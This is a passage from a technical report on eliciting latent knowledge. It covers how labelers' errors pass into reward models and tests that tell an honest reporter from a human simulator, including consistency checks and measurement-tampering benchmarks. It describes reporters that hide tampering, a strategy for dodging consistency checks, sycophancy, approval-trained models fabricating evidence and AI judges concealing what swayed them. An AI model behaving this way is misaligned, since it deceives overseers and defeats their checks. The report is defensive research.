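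With better methods, people's reports look more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes or movies described by nine attributes, and then report the weights they had used. The researchers fitted several possible rules to each person's choices instead of assuming a weighted sum, which described only 40 percent of participants. Reported weights correlated with fitted weights at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of movies. Participants were also more accurate about their own weights than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were not just inferring the weights from those choices.

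These results are encouraging, but the participants were stating preferences between options that the researchers had already divided into attributes, and they reported their weights immediately afterward. They were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Describing her own cue policy is harder for a labeler who has spent months judging whether code is sound. Her account is probably most useful for finding cues that the developer forgot to list. The developer can then estimate the weights of those cues from her ratings.

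### Why labels cannot separate truth from error

More ratings, better-chosen patches and a longer list of cues can improve a model of the engineer, but even a perfect model would not show where she is wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a similar result about people's goals. They assume that an observer already knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and wants to infer the person's goals.

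The policy results from a goal, written as a reward function *R*, and a planner *p*, which turns the goal into actions and contains all the person's biases and limitations. The observer has to find an *R* and a *p* for which *p*(*R*) equals the policy. Such a planner exists for any goal, because a planner can output the observed policy regardless of the goal. For example, someone who eats cake every night might love cake and plan well, or want to lose weight and plan badly.

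Simplicity does not single out the correct explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and planner together, and show that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. In one, the person has no goals and just acts this way. In another, the goal is to do exactly what the person does, and the planner is perfect. Each needs little more than a description of the policy itself. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person who pursues a goal sensibly from one who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it.

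A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program because it has to specify the strength of every bias, for example that an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally and call it a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

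The same argument applies to labels, with the truth in place of the goal and the labeler's errors in place of the planner's. Without noise, the engineer's rating is 0.6·X1 + 0.5·X2, where X1 is the test results and X2 is the polish. X3 is the property she cannot see. Each row below splits her rating into a claim about soundness and an error, which always add up to the same rating.

| Description of the engineer | Soundness | Her error |
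|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.6·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0 |
| Swayed by polish | 0.6·X1 | 0.5·X2 |
| Swayed by test results | 0.5·X2 | 0.6·X1 |
| Always backward | −0.6·X1 − 0.5·X2 | 1.2·X1 + X2 |
| Correct description | 0.6·X1 + 0.6·X3 | 0.5·X2 − 0.6·X3 |

Every row fits any set of ratings equally well. A developer who chooses the simplest row will probably choose the one in which the labeler is always right, and a reporter built on that row is the human simulator.

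People make sensible judgments about one another's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behavior that don't come from observation alone. Machine learning researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and otherwise err at random. Applied to the engineer, this assumption filters out her random errors but treats her liking for polish as knowledge.

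Knowledge about code gives the developer a better assumption. Rewriting the explanation of a patch without changing its code cannot affect whether the patch works. If the labeler's rating rises when only the wording improves, the developer can tell that the rise is an error without knowing whether the patch works.

Questions of fact also have an advantage over questions about goals, because someone can sometimes find out the answer. Using Meehl's data, Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, compared linear models of clinicians' judgments and of patients' actual diagnoses. The clinicians gave signs of illness too much weight relative to signs of health. Without the diagnoses, Ganzach could have found that they weighted signs of illness heavily, but not that they did so too heavily.

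The developer can do the same with patches of known soundness. If there are 50 such patches and the cues are independent, the estimated effect of polish on true soundness has a standard error of 0.11. That is small enough to distinguish polish's real effect of 0 from the weight of 0.5 that the engineer gives it. If polish and test results are correlated at 0.9, the standard error rises to 0.26, and the developer needs about 260 known patches to bring it back to 0.11.

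Even then, subtracting the bias doesn't reveal the truth. Removing 0.5·X2 from the engineer's policy leaves 0.6·X1, which has a correlation of only 0.60 with true soundness, the highest that the two visible cues allow. Polish accounts for about 20 percent of the mean squared difference between her labels and the truth. The property she cannot see accounts for 28 percent, and noise accounts for the rest.

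A model of the engineer is more useful for deciding which labels to check. In the original example, where the three features are independent, she overrates half of all patches. If everything follows a bell curve, she overrates about 80 percent of the patches in the top tenth for polish. A developer who can examine only a few patches closely will find many more inflated ratings there than in a random sample. The developer won't find her errors about X3 this way, because nothing she can see distinguishes those patches from the rest.

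## Which cues people weight when they rate AI answers

Large public datasets contain people's ratings of chatbots' answers. Most raters gave too few ratings to reveal how they individually weight different cues, but the pooled ratings show which cues raters reward on average. A model trained on the ratings can learn those cues.

### What raters reward and what they say matters

Chen and colleagues reanalyzed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people living in 35 countries talked to chatbots. Participants first scored how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them. Each then had up to seven conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 ratings of 21 models.

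Chen and colleagues compared different answers to the same message on twelve features of the text, which they measured but did not vary. They chose seven to match qualities in the survey, such as the density of numbers and names to match factuality. The survey did not cover the other five, which included length, formatting and refusals.

| Feature of the answer | Points added per standard deviation | Matching quality in the survey |
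|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the message | 3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | None |
| Coherence | 1.58 | Fluency |
| Cautionary phrases | 0.05 | Safety |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | None |

These weights control for which model wrote each answer, so they don't simply reflect better models writing longer answers. The twelve features, the model and the answer's position on the screen together explain about 26 percent of the variation in ratings within a conversation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.51. The corresponding figure in lens-model studies, R_s, averages 0.80, but those studies usually fit a separate equation to each judge. Raters differ most in how they weight length. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of raters prefer shorter answers.

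People's stated priorities poorly predicted these weights. When participants prioritized a quality one standard deviation more, the weight on the matching text feature rose by only 0.09 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues then replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. Participants who emphasized factuality more, for instance, gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people found factual. The average effect across the seven qualities was 0.93 points, and it disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality.

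Raters may know which qualities they want without knowing which cues they use to detect them. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference to how factual an answer seemed. Someone who says they value facts but rewards length may therefore be sincere. Participants' stated reasons for their choices also matched their impressions of the chosen answer much more closely than its measured features.

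Comments about concrete features were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared raters' written explanations with features that software had found in the answers. About 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the four features that most distinguished the two answers, compared with 33 percent for four features chosen at random from the rest.

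### When a cue becomes an inherited error

Rewarding length is good judgment if longer answers really are more accurate. To show that a labeler's error has passed into a model, researchers have to establish three things:

- Raters give weight to the cue.
- The cue is a poor guide to the truth in the answers they rate.
- A model trained on their ratings relies on the cue because of those ratings.

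There is some evidence that length misleads people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. But the overall effect of length on labels is modest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that choosing the longer answer matches 57.1 percent of people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, and 57.7 percent in PRISM.

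Citations mislead raters more clearly. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations made an answer more likely to win (coefficient 0.285), but irrelevant ones had almost the same effect (0.273).

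Researchers rating answers in their own field seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025), a similar website for scientific questions, found that they clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

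The two analyses of the researchers' votes reach different results on length. *SciArena* reports a positive weight for it, but Hou and colleagues found no significant effect after controlling for, among other things, how much content appeared in only one of the answers. Some of the apparent weight on length may therefore be weight on content, which is another example of the missing-cue problem.

As Chen and colleagues note, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of people's preferences, and that a model of those preferences favored sycophantic answers over truthful ones.

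Later studies suggest that both preferences depend on the setting. Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets. In one, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, expressing uncertainty lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. In PRISM, where many conversations concerned contentious topics, asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested cues by having a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, such as flattery, jargon or a list. Three people compared each pair of versions. When the added feature was flattery, they chose the flattering version only about half the time. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because praising a user's question is milder than endorsing a false belief.

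Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models, which learn from preference labels to score new answers. Across five features, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. A model that chooses jargon more often than people do is not simulating those people, and may have exaggerated a pattern in its training labels. When only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, that answer was labeled better 54.4 percent of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5 percent.

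In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained another reward model on the same dataset and tested it on pairs of good and bad answers. Each answer in the benchmark comes in three styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted, so style doesn't indicate which answer is better.

| Style of the two answers | Reward model picks the better answer |
|---|---|
| Better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% |
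| Same style | 70.6% |
| Worse answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model does worse than chance when style favors the worse answer. Formatted answers tend to get better labels and the model relies on formatting, but this doesn't show that the labelers made mistakes. If formatted answers in the training data were usually better, the labelers judged well and the model learned a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

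An experiment by Laubrock shows that training on correct labels can produce such a shortcut. A language model learned from 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to tell human from AI writing. It scored a d′ of 2.18 on newspaper articles and −0.58 on short chat messages, where d′ measures how well answers separate the two kinds of text and 0 is chance. The model did worse than chance on chats because the features that distinguish AI-written news indicate human writing there.

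Laubrock also trained models on random labels and on labels that followed a stereotype about formal writing. Compared with random labels, the stereotyped labels improved answers on textbook summaries, where the stereotype was valid. They seemed to worsen answers on newspaper articles, where it was false, but that difference was not reliable. Training models on different labels for the same texts helps separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the texts.

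Movva and colleagues made this kind of comparison using votes from Chatbot Arena. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the strongest examples were refusals of toxic requests. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9 percent on the safety part of a benchmark where guessing would score 25 percent. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes that most strongly showed this preference, a newly trained model scored 46.2 percent. This is good evidence that the first model had learned the preference from the labels.

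However, the criterion there was safety. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, and voters who wanted unsafe content were not mistaken about what the answers contained. On truth, *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which models trained on human approval learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated or selective. Approval rose while correctness barely changed. Raters' errors evidently shaped these models, but we can't tell from a rise in approval which cue misled the raters.

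| Cue | Raters reward or penalize it | It is a poor guide | A model learned it from the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in PRISM (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Irrelevant citations (Miroyan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Length and formatting (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, in the training labels | Yes, in the benchmark | Probably, but perhaps from correct labels |
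| Refusals (Movva and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for safety | Yes |

### When the labeler is a language model

Developers often use language models as judges in place of people. Hou and colleagues had four models judge answers that researchers had compared. The researchers could open the cited sources, while the models had only the text. All four models gave more weight to varied sources than the researchers did, with effects of 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The effect of citation count varied by model. An increase of one standard deviation made an answer 12.8 points less likely to win with Skywork, a model trained for judging, but had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen. Replacing one AI judge with another can therefore change which errors enter the labels.

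AI judges may also favor flattering answers more than people do. The three judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering version of an answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI judges' explanations mention the cues that sway them in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They gave pairs of answers invented labels, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)", and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Qwen3 mentioned them in 57 percent of its explanations, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. The judges gave only brief explanations, which may account for some omissions, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

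*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found, using 500 test scenarios, that a model's ability to identify a cue doesn't show how strongly the cue affects its judgment. Measuring that effect therefore requires changing the cue, not just asking the model whether it noticed the cue. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested how cues affect models when they answer questions themselves. Their accuracy was 49.9 percent with neutral filler text, but 30.0 percent when the prompt attributed a wrong answer to an expert.

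These experiments measure how judges weight cues, not what a model trained on their labels would learn. The student models in Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments did copy some of their AI teachers' errors, so it is reasonable to worry that such a model would learn to weight cues as the judges do.

### Listing a team's suspect cues before training

Suppose a team compares pairs of answers to factual questions, and the developer wants to know which cues mislead them.

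1. **Collect candidate cues.** The developer asks labelers about concrete features, such as length, and reads their comments on past choices. Software can suggest more. Movva and colleagues' method finds features that predict the labels, and *Inverse Constitutional AI* finds written principles that help a language model reproduce them.
2. **Estimate the weights.** A regression compares answers to the same question and includes all the candidates together, so that length gets less of the credit for content.
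3. **Compare the labels with known answers.** For each cue, the developer separates the pairs where the correct answer has more of it from those where the wrong answer does. The table below gives invented results for 200 pairs, split evenly for each cue.
4. **Rewrite some answers.** The developer changes one cue, keeps the content fixed and asks the team to compare the versions. This shows, for example, whether citations sway labelers even when they don't make an answer longer.

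| Cue | Labelers right when the correct answer has more of it | Labelers right when the wrong answer has more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 81% | 57% |
| Length | 73% | 65% |
| Expressions of doubt | 58% | 80% |

Citations and expressions of doubt go on the list because both gaps exceed three standard errors. The gap for length is only 1.2 standard errors, and the developer would need about 530 known pairs to bring it to two.

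The developer should also check combinations of cues. Labelers are right more than half the time in every cell of the table, but they might be right only 40 percent of the time when the wrong answer has more citations and the correct one expresses more doubt. A model that recognizes such pairs of answers would match more labels by choosing the wrong answer, so the developer should check those labels first.

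## Building tests on which the two reporters disagree

A developer who knows which cues mislead the labelers can use that knowledge to test a trained reporter. Overall accuracy is a poor test, because a reporter can borrow a good deal from the labeler's opinion and lose very little accuracy. In the code-patch example, suppose a reporter's answers are 70 percent direct translation and 30 percent human simulation:

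Mixed reporter = 0.6·X1 + 0.15·X2 + 0.42·X3

As before, X1 is a patch's test results, X2 is the polish of its explanation, and X3 is the soundness property that the engineer cannot see. The mixed reporter's answers correlate with true soundness at 0.82 and rank 81 percent of random pairs correctly, compared with 0.85 and 82 percent for the pure translator. But for a patch with average X3, test results one standard deviation below average and polish two above, the translator's answer is −0.6 and the mixed reporter's is −0.3. The mixed reporter's warning is therefore half as strong on the kind of patch that the engineer overrates.

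Four behavioral tests can expose the difference. Most of them require some patches whose soundness the developer has learned without relying on the engineer.

### Finding cases where the labeler should be wrong

The engineer's fitted cue policy is 0.6·X1 + 0.5·X2, so two standard deviations of polish outweigh one of test results. The developer can therefore look for pairs in which patch A's test results are one standard deviation better than patch B's, but B's explanation is two standard deviations more polished. The policy always predicts a higher rating for B in these pairs. If everything else varies as usual, A is the sounder patch in about 70 percent of them, whereas the policy misranks only 35 percent of randomly chosen pairs.

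The developer then has to find out which patch is sounder without relying on the engineer's cues, perhaps by running both for several months or proving mathematically that one is correct.

A cue policy helps find only the errors that come from its listed cues. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method that needs no list. It starts from training sets in which a misleading feature matches the label in every example, such as photographs that always show waterbirds over water. A classifier that uses only the background fits these labels perfectly. The method trains several classifiers that fit the same labels but give different answers on new, unlabeled examples. A few true labels can then show which classifier to keep.

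*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method. ACE repeatedly finds the unlabeled examples on which its classifiers disagree most and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on them. The developer has to set a minimum share of new examples on which the classifiers should disagree. Across six datasets, a minimum of 10 percent gave better results than any other method when the true share was 10 percent. A minimum of 50 percent worked poorly when the true share was lower.

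A developer with two candidate reporters can often tell which is better from a few true answers. In the code-patch example, the translator is right on 77 percent of the pairs that it and the simulator rank differently, so the majority of nine such pairs would favor the translator 96 percent of the time. However, both candidates could rely on misleading cues, in which case neither is a translator.

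### Counting which side the reporter takes

The developer next collects pairs on which the engineer's predicted rating differs from the truth, and counts how often the reporter's answer matches the truth.

| Reporter | Sides with the truth |
|---|---|
| Direct translator | 70% |
| Mixed reporter | 55% |
| Random guesses | 50% |
| Test results alone | 39% |
| Human simulator | 0% |

The translator falls short of 100 percent because the predictor doesn't represent everything that affects soundness. A pure simulator is easy to identify from the count, but intermediate scores are hard to interpret. The mixed reporter scores about the same as guessing. A reporter that uses only test results ignores polish but still scores below 50 percent, because it also lacks information about X3. A score of 55 percent could also come from a reporter that translates on some kinds of patch and simulates on others,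 so the developer should count separately for each suspect cue.

The comparison should use the engineer's predicted ratings rather than her actual ones. Some of her mistakes are random, and the simulator doesn't repeat those. Of the pairs that her actual ratings put in the wrong order, the simulator would order 33 percent correctly even with no information about X3.

### Changing a cue, then changing the truth

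A more direct test is to edit the patches. The developer first rewrites an explanation without changing the code, then plants a fault that the tests don't catch and leaves the explanation as it was.

| Change to the patch | Translator | Mixed reporter | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish rises by one standard deviation | 0 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| X3 falls by one standard deviation | −0.60 | −0.42 | 0 |

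The mixed reporter's response to polish is 30 percent of the simulator's, and its response to the fault is 70 percent of the translator's, matching the proportions in the mixture. Changing the test results would not help tell the three reporters apart, because they all give those results a weight of 0.6. In a real project, the developer could estimate the simulator's response to polish from the engineer's cue policy, but wouldn't know how strongly a pure translator should respond to the fault.

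Both edits can change more than the developer intends. A new explanation may be longer as well as better written, so the developer should also try rewrites that keep the quality of the writing the same and measure how much the reporter's answers change. A planted fault may leave signs the engineer can see, so the developer can ask her to rate both versions of the patch without telling her which has the fault. If her ratings differ on average, the edit has changed something visible to her.

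If the reporter doesn't respond to the fault, it may be a simulator, or the predictor may have missed the fault. We can't tell which from behavior alone. If the reporter does respond while the engineer's ratings stay the same, that is good evidence that it uses information she doesn't.

A test can also change the labeler and keep the question the same. Harris and colleagues did this in their addition experiment by training another version of the model with a description of the evaluator's suggestibility in each prompt, then varying the description at test time. The model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong sums when the prompt described a strict evaluator, and more when it described a suggestible one. Whether a sum is right doesn't depend on who checks it, so this shift shows that the answers depended on the evaluator.

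The lack of a shift is much weaker evidence. Models that had trained without descriptions, or with descriptions in random order, accepted nearly half of the wrong sums whatever description they received, so ignoring the description did not make them more honest. Even with correct descriptions, three of the nine training runs did not remove the original model's tendency to agree.

### Testing what the visible cues leave unexplained

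The last behavioral test calculates C, the residual correlation from the lens model equation, with the reporter in place of the judge. The developer uses the two visible cues to predict both the truth and the reporter's answers, subtracts each prediction from the actual values, and correlates the two sets of residuals.

For the pure translator, the remainder of the truth is 0.6·X3 plus noise, with a variance of 0.36 + 0.28 = 0.64. The remainder of its answers is 0.6·X3, with a variance of 0.36. The covariance between them is also 0.36, so

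C = 0.36 / (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.75

The rest of the equation follows. The best prediction from the visible cues is 0.6·X1 for both the truth and the answers, so G is 1. R_e is 0.60, and R_s is 0.71. The translator's achievement is therefore

1 × 0.60 × 0.71 + 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.42 + 0.42 ≈ 0.85

Half of its achievement comes from information outside the visible cues. The simulator's answers leave no remainder, and if they contained a little unrelated noise, C would be 0. With 50 patches of known soundness, a true C of 0 would usually produce an estimate between −0.3 and 0.3, which the developer could easily distinguish from 0.75.

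This report applies C to trained reporters, a use that lens-model researchers have not validated. C can show that a reporter uses something beyond the listed cues, but not how much. The mixed reporter's remainder, 0.42·X3, is smaller than the translator's but has the same pattern, so its C is also 0.75. Even a reporter that was 99 percent simulator would have a C of 0.75 if its answers contained no noise. The developer needs the editing tests to find out how much a reporter relies on anything beyond the listed cues.

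A simulator can also raise a false alarm if the developer's list leaves out a cue that the engineer can see. Suppose a reporter perfectly simulates the engineer with a hunch about X3, and her rating without noise is 0.6·X1 + 0.5·X2 + 0.3·X3. The reporter's remainder is 0.3·X3, and C is again 0.75. To guard against this, the developer can calculate C for the engineer's own ratings. If her C is above zero, the reporter may have got its extra information from her.

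Nonlinear patterns that the engineer follows have a similar effect, because a weighted sum misses them in both the truth and the simulator's answers. Using a more flexible model of the visible cues reduces this risk, and so does comparing patches whose visible cues are nearly identical.

A test can wrongly flag an honest reporter when a suspect cue is real evidence about the truth. Suppose careful programmers write better explanations, so that X1, X2 and X3 all have pairwise correlations of 0.5. A regression of the pure translator's answers on the two visible cues then gives polish a weight of 0.20, although the translator never uses it, because polish is correlated with the omitted X3. Rewriting the explanation would reveal the true weight of 0, but only if the predictor already has X3. If the predictor is uncertain about X3, an honest reporter should treat polish as evidence of care. It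 may then rate a patch more highly after the rewrite because it has no information that the developer rewrote the explanation.

### Independent cues or representative cases

A factorial design combines every level of each feature with every level of the others. For example, three levels of test results, three levels of polish, and a fault that is present or absent make 18 kinds of patch. If each kind appears equally often, the features are independent and the developer can measure the effect of each one precisely. But a reporter, like an engineer, may treat odd combinations, such as a flawless explanation for code that fails every test, differently from ordinary patches.

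Brunswik's representative design avoids this problem by sampling cases from the judge's normal surroundings, though researchers interpreted this ideal in different ways. *Studies Reviewed in Part II*, by Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, lists 143 studies of judgment that they examined to review how researchers had used representative design. For each study, they checked whether the cases were real or constructed, how the researchers had sampled the cases and combined the cues, and whether the researchers claimed the task was realistic.

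The two reporters rarely disagree on representative cases. Suppose disagreement cases make up 5 percent of ordinary patches, and a reporter is wrong on 40 percent of them and 2 percent of the rest. Its overall error rate is only 3.9 percent, and a random sample of 200 patches contains about ten disagreement cases. The developer can instead draw half of the sample from real patches with conflicting cues, measure the error rate for each kind of patch, and weight the two rates by how common each kind is.

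These weights should reflect the mix of cases the reporter will face in use. The SmartVault selects plans that look good to people, so plans that fool them will be far more common in use than in a random sample. The 40 percent error rate therefore matters more than the 3.9 percent average. Brunswik's principle supports using many disagreement cases here, because the reporter will often face them.

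*Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) provides some evidence for choosing difficult cases deliberately. It compared models of behavior fitted to data from adversarially constructed environments with models fitted to data from random ones. With the same number of training environments, the models fitted to adversarial data performed better on their worst held-out environment. The experiment had only 14 environments and tested models of behavior, not reporters. Still, it suggests that random sampling is an inefficient way to prepare for the worst case.

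### Labels from the person who planted the fault

In the proposal by Christiano and colleagues, a trusted operator writes the SmartVault's labels. A security engineer who plants a fault has the same advantage over the reviewer as that operator.

Such labels catch a reporter that copies the reviewer, but not the thorough human simulator that checks every trick a person could think of. Christiano and colleagues argue that the direct translator has no advantage over this simulator on the operator's data. If the predictor forecasts that the video will look normal despite the tampering, it must have identified the trick. Because a person came up with the trick, the best possible reasoning with human concepts will identify it too. If the predictor misses the trick, the translator also gives the wrong answer.

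AI assistants could help operators run experiments and learn new things, so that they could plan attacks beyond their original understanding. But a reporter could still pass by reasoning with the best model of the world that people and their assistants had reached. Christiano and colleagues think that training a network may take fewer resources than doing science to gain some kinds of knowledge. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The predictor could therefore model attacks that no operator could plan with reasonable resources.

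Another option is for people to adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. But that model might have no concept of a diamond, and then people could not use it to write labels about diamonds.

This worst-case argument gives no estimate of how often training produces such a thorough simulator. In practice, operator-labeled tests are most informative when the people who plant the faults know much more than those who labeled the training data. If a reporter trained on ordinary engineers' labels finds faults that only specialists understand, it isn't simply copying the engineers. It might still miss a fault that the specialists couldn't have planted.

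### Checking answers against one another

Some tests can expose a simulator without anyone knowing the true answers. A developer could compare two nearly identical plans for the SmartVault, with tampering that is obvious in one and hard to see in the other. If the reporter mentions only the tampering that people would notice, it is probably simulating them.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical check. In their example, a robber tries to steal the diamond. Across all the plans considered, the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans have an innocent-looking property, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor has learned that X can corrupt the camera's software and that the chance of tampering is 49 percent when X is present. People can see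 X but still put the chance of tampering at 1 percent.

When X is present, the diamond appears safe in about 50 percent of the predicted videos, but people would expect 2 percent. A human simulator has to explain these videos using the people's model, in which tampering and a successful defense are equally likely. When the diamond appears safe, the simulator therefore reports tampering about half the time and a successful defense about half the time. Each report occurs in about 25 percent of all plans with X.

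| Reported in plans with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| The vault stops the robber | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | At most 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator almost never reports both events, because either one is enough to explain the video. This creates a strong negative correlation between its reports of two unrelated events. Training can penalize a reporter for such correlations, even if nobody knows what happened under any particular plan.

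A bad reporter can also pass this check. It can start from the simulator's answers, search for pairs of events with suspicious correlations, and adjust its answers to remove those correlations. For example, it could report tampering in 29 percent of plans with X, a successful defense in 29 percent, and both in 8.6 percent. The diamond would still appear safe in 50 percent of the videos, and the two events would look unrelated, but the reporter would leave much of the tampering unreported.

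To make these adjustments, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. This could require running the predictor on many inputs, which might take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues suggest instead using an intermediate model that is twice the size of the people's model and can identify many of people's errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the people's model, running the intermediate model many times could still take less computation than translation.

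They consider their argument "very far from watertight" and think a richer set of checks might favor honesty. Computational complexity theory offers one reason for hope. A weak verifier can check many more claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate, because each must give answers consistent with the other's without knowing what the other was asked. A reporter is in a similar position when it has no information about which answers the developer will compare.

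### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

Researchers began testing related methods on language models in 2023. That year, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues) presented four datasets in which several yes-or-no measurements take the place of the labeler. Measurement tampering means interfering with measurements so that they indicate a good outcome that didn't happen. The researchers' post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes detecting such tampering as probably the most important and tractable kind of eliciting latent knowledge.

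Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. A real positive is an example where all the measurements are positive and the outcome is good. A fake positive has the same measurements but a bad outcome, so the two reporters disagree on it. In the untrusted part, methods could train on the measurements but not on the true outcomes. Roger and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one.

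| Dataset | Measurements | Example of a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents of a simulated vault | A program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and alters the other two readings | Four methods did much better than simple baselines |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would learn from a bank's website, a phone call and transaction records | An AI misses its profit target and forges the evidence | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
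| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions or a film reference | Unrelated instructions add the same features | The best method beat the baselines but not a model trained on the truth |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and every test uses two equal numbers | No method clearly beat the simplest baselines |

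The function dataset is the closest to the code-patch example, but its result is hard to interpret. The models were poor at predicting the test results, and training on the true answers didn't make them good at judging correctness either, so they may have contained little information to extract. In the story dataset, a model trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, so the information was there and the other methods failed to extract all of it. Some classifiers fitted to the trusted stories rated fake positives above real ones more often than not.

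Roger and colleagues used small models (350 million to 7 billion parameters) and mostly artificial texts. No AI system was trying to avoid detection. A planner that learned to choose actions the detector missed would be a much harder test.

Daniels and colleagues later applied ACE to this benchmark, where it did about as well as earlier methods without using any measurements from the untrusted part. This is encouraging for developers who have reliable labels only for easy cases, because ACE needs just those labels and some unlabeled hard cases.

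Researchers can also build disagreement cases into a model's training. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes "quirky" models, which answer accurately when the prompt contains one set of names and follow an unreliable rule when it contains another. The researchers know both answers to every question, so they can separate the questions where the answers agree from those where they differ. Their best method for detecting the unreliable rule scored 0.93 on questions where the answers agreed and 0.96 where they differed, with 0.5 being chance. Because it scored well even where the answers agreed, it was detecting the rule and not just wrong answers.

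The results varied between datasets, and one dataset had a flaw that is easy to introduce when building such tests. In a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 95 percent of the easy questions used in training and "false" for more than 95 percent of the hard questions used in testing. A method might have failed there because of this change in the answers, so its failure is weak evidence that it could not recognize the rule. A developer who trains on easy patches and tests on hard ones should check that both sets contain similar shares of sound patches.

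These benchmarks use automatic measurements or fixed rules instead of people, so a method that works on them may not work on real labelers' errors. Friedl and colleagues would still like to see new benchmarks, as well as models that contain deliberately hidden knowledge. A benchmark closer to the code-patch problem would combine engineers' actual ratings of patches, known faults they missed, and edited versions of the same patches.

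## Looking inside the model for truth and for the labeler's opinion

A reporter's answers alone don't show why it didn't report a planted fault. If the developer finds the fault in the predictor's internal state, the information was there and the reporter's answer omitted it. Internal evidence can also help in hard cases, where nobody has true answers to compare with the reporter's. But the developer has to show that the internal state represents the truth, and not just what a labeler would say.

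### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for some property of the input, such as whether a patch is sound. Training the probe changes these weights but not the model.

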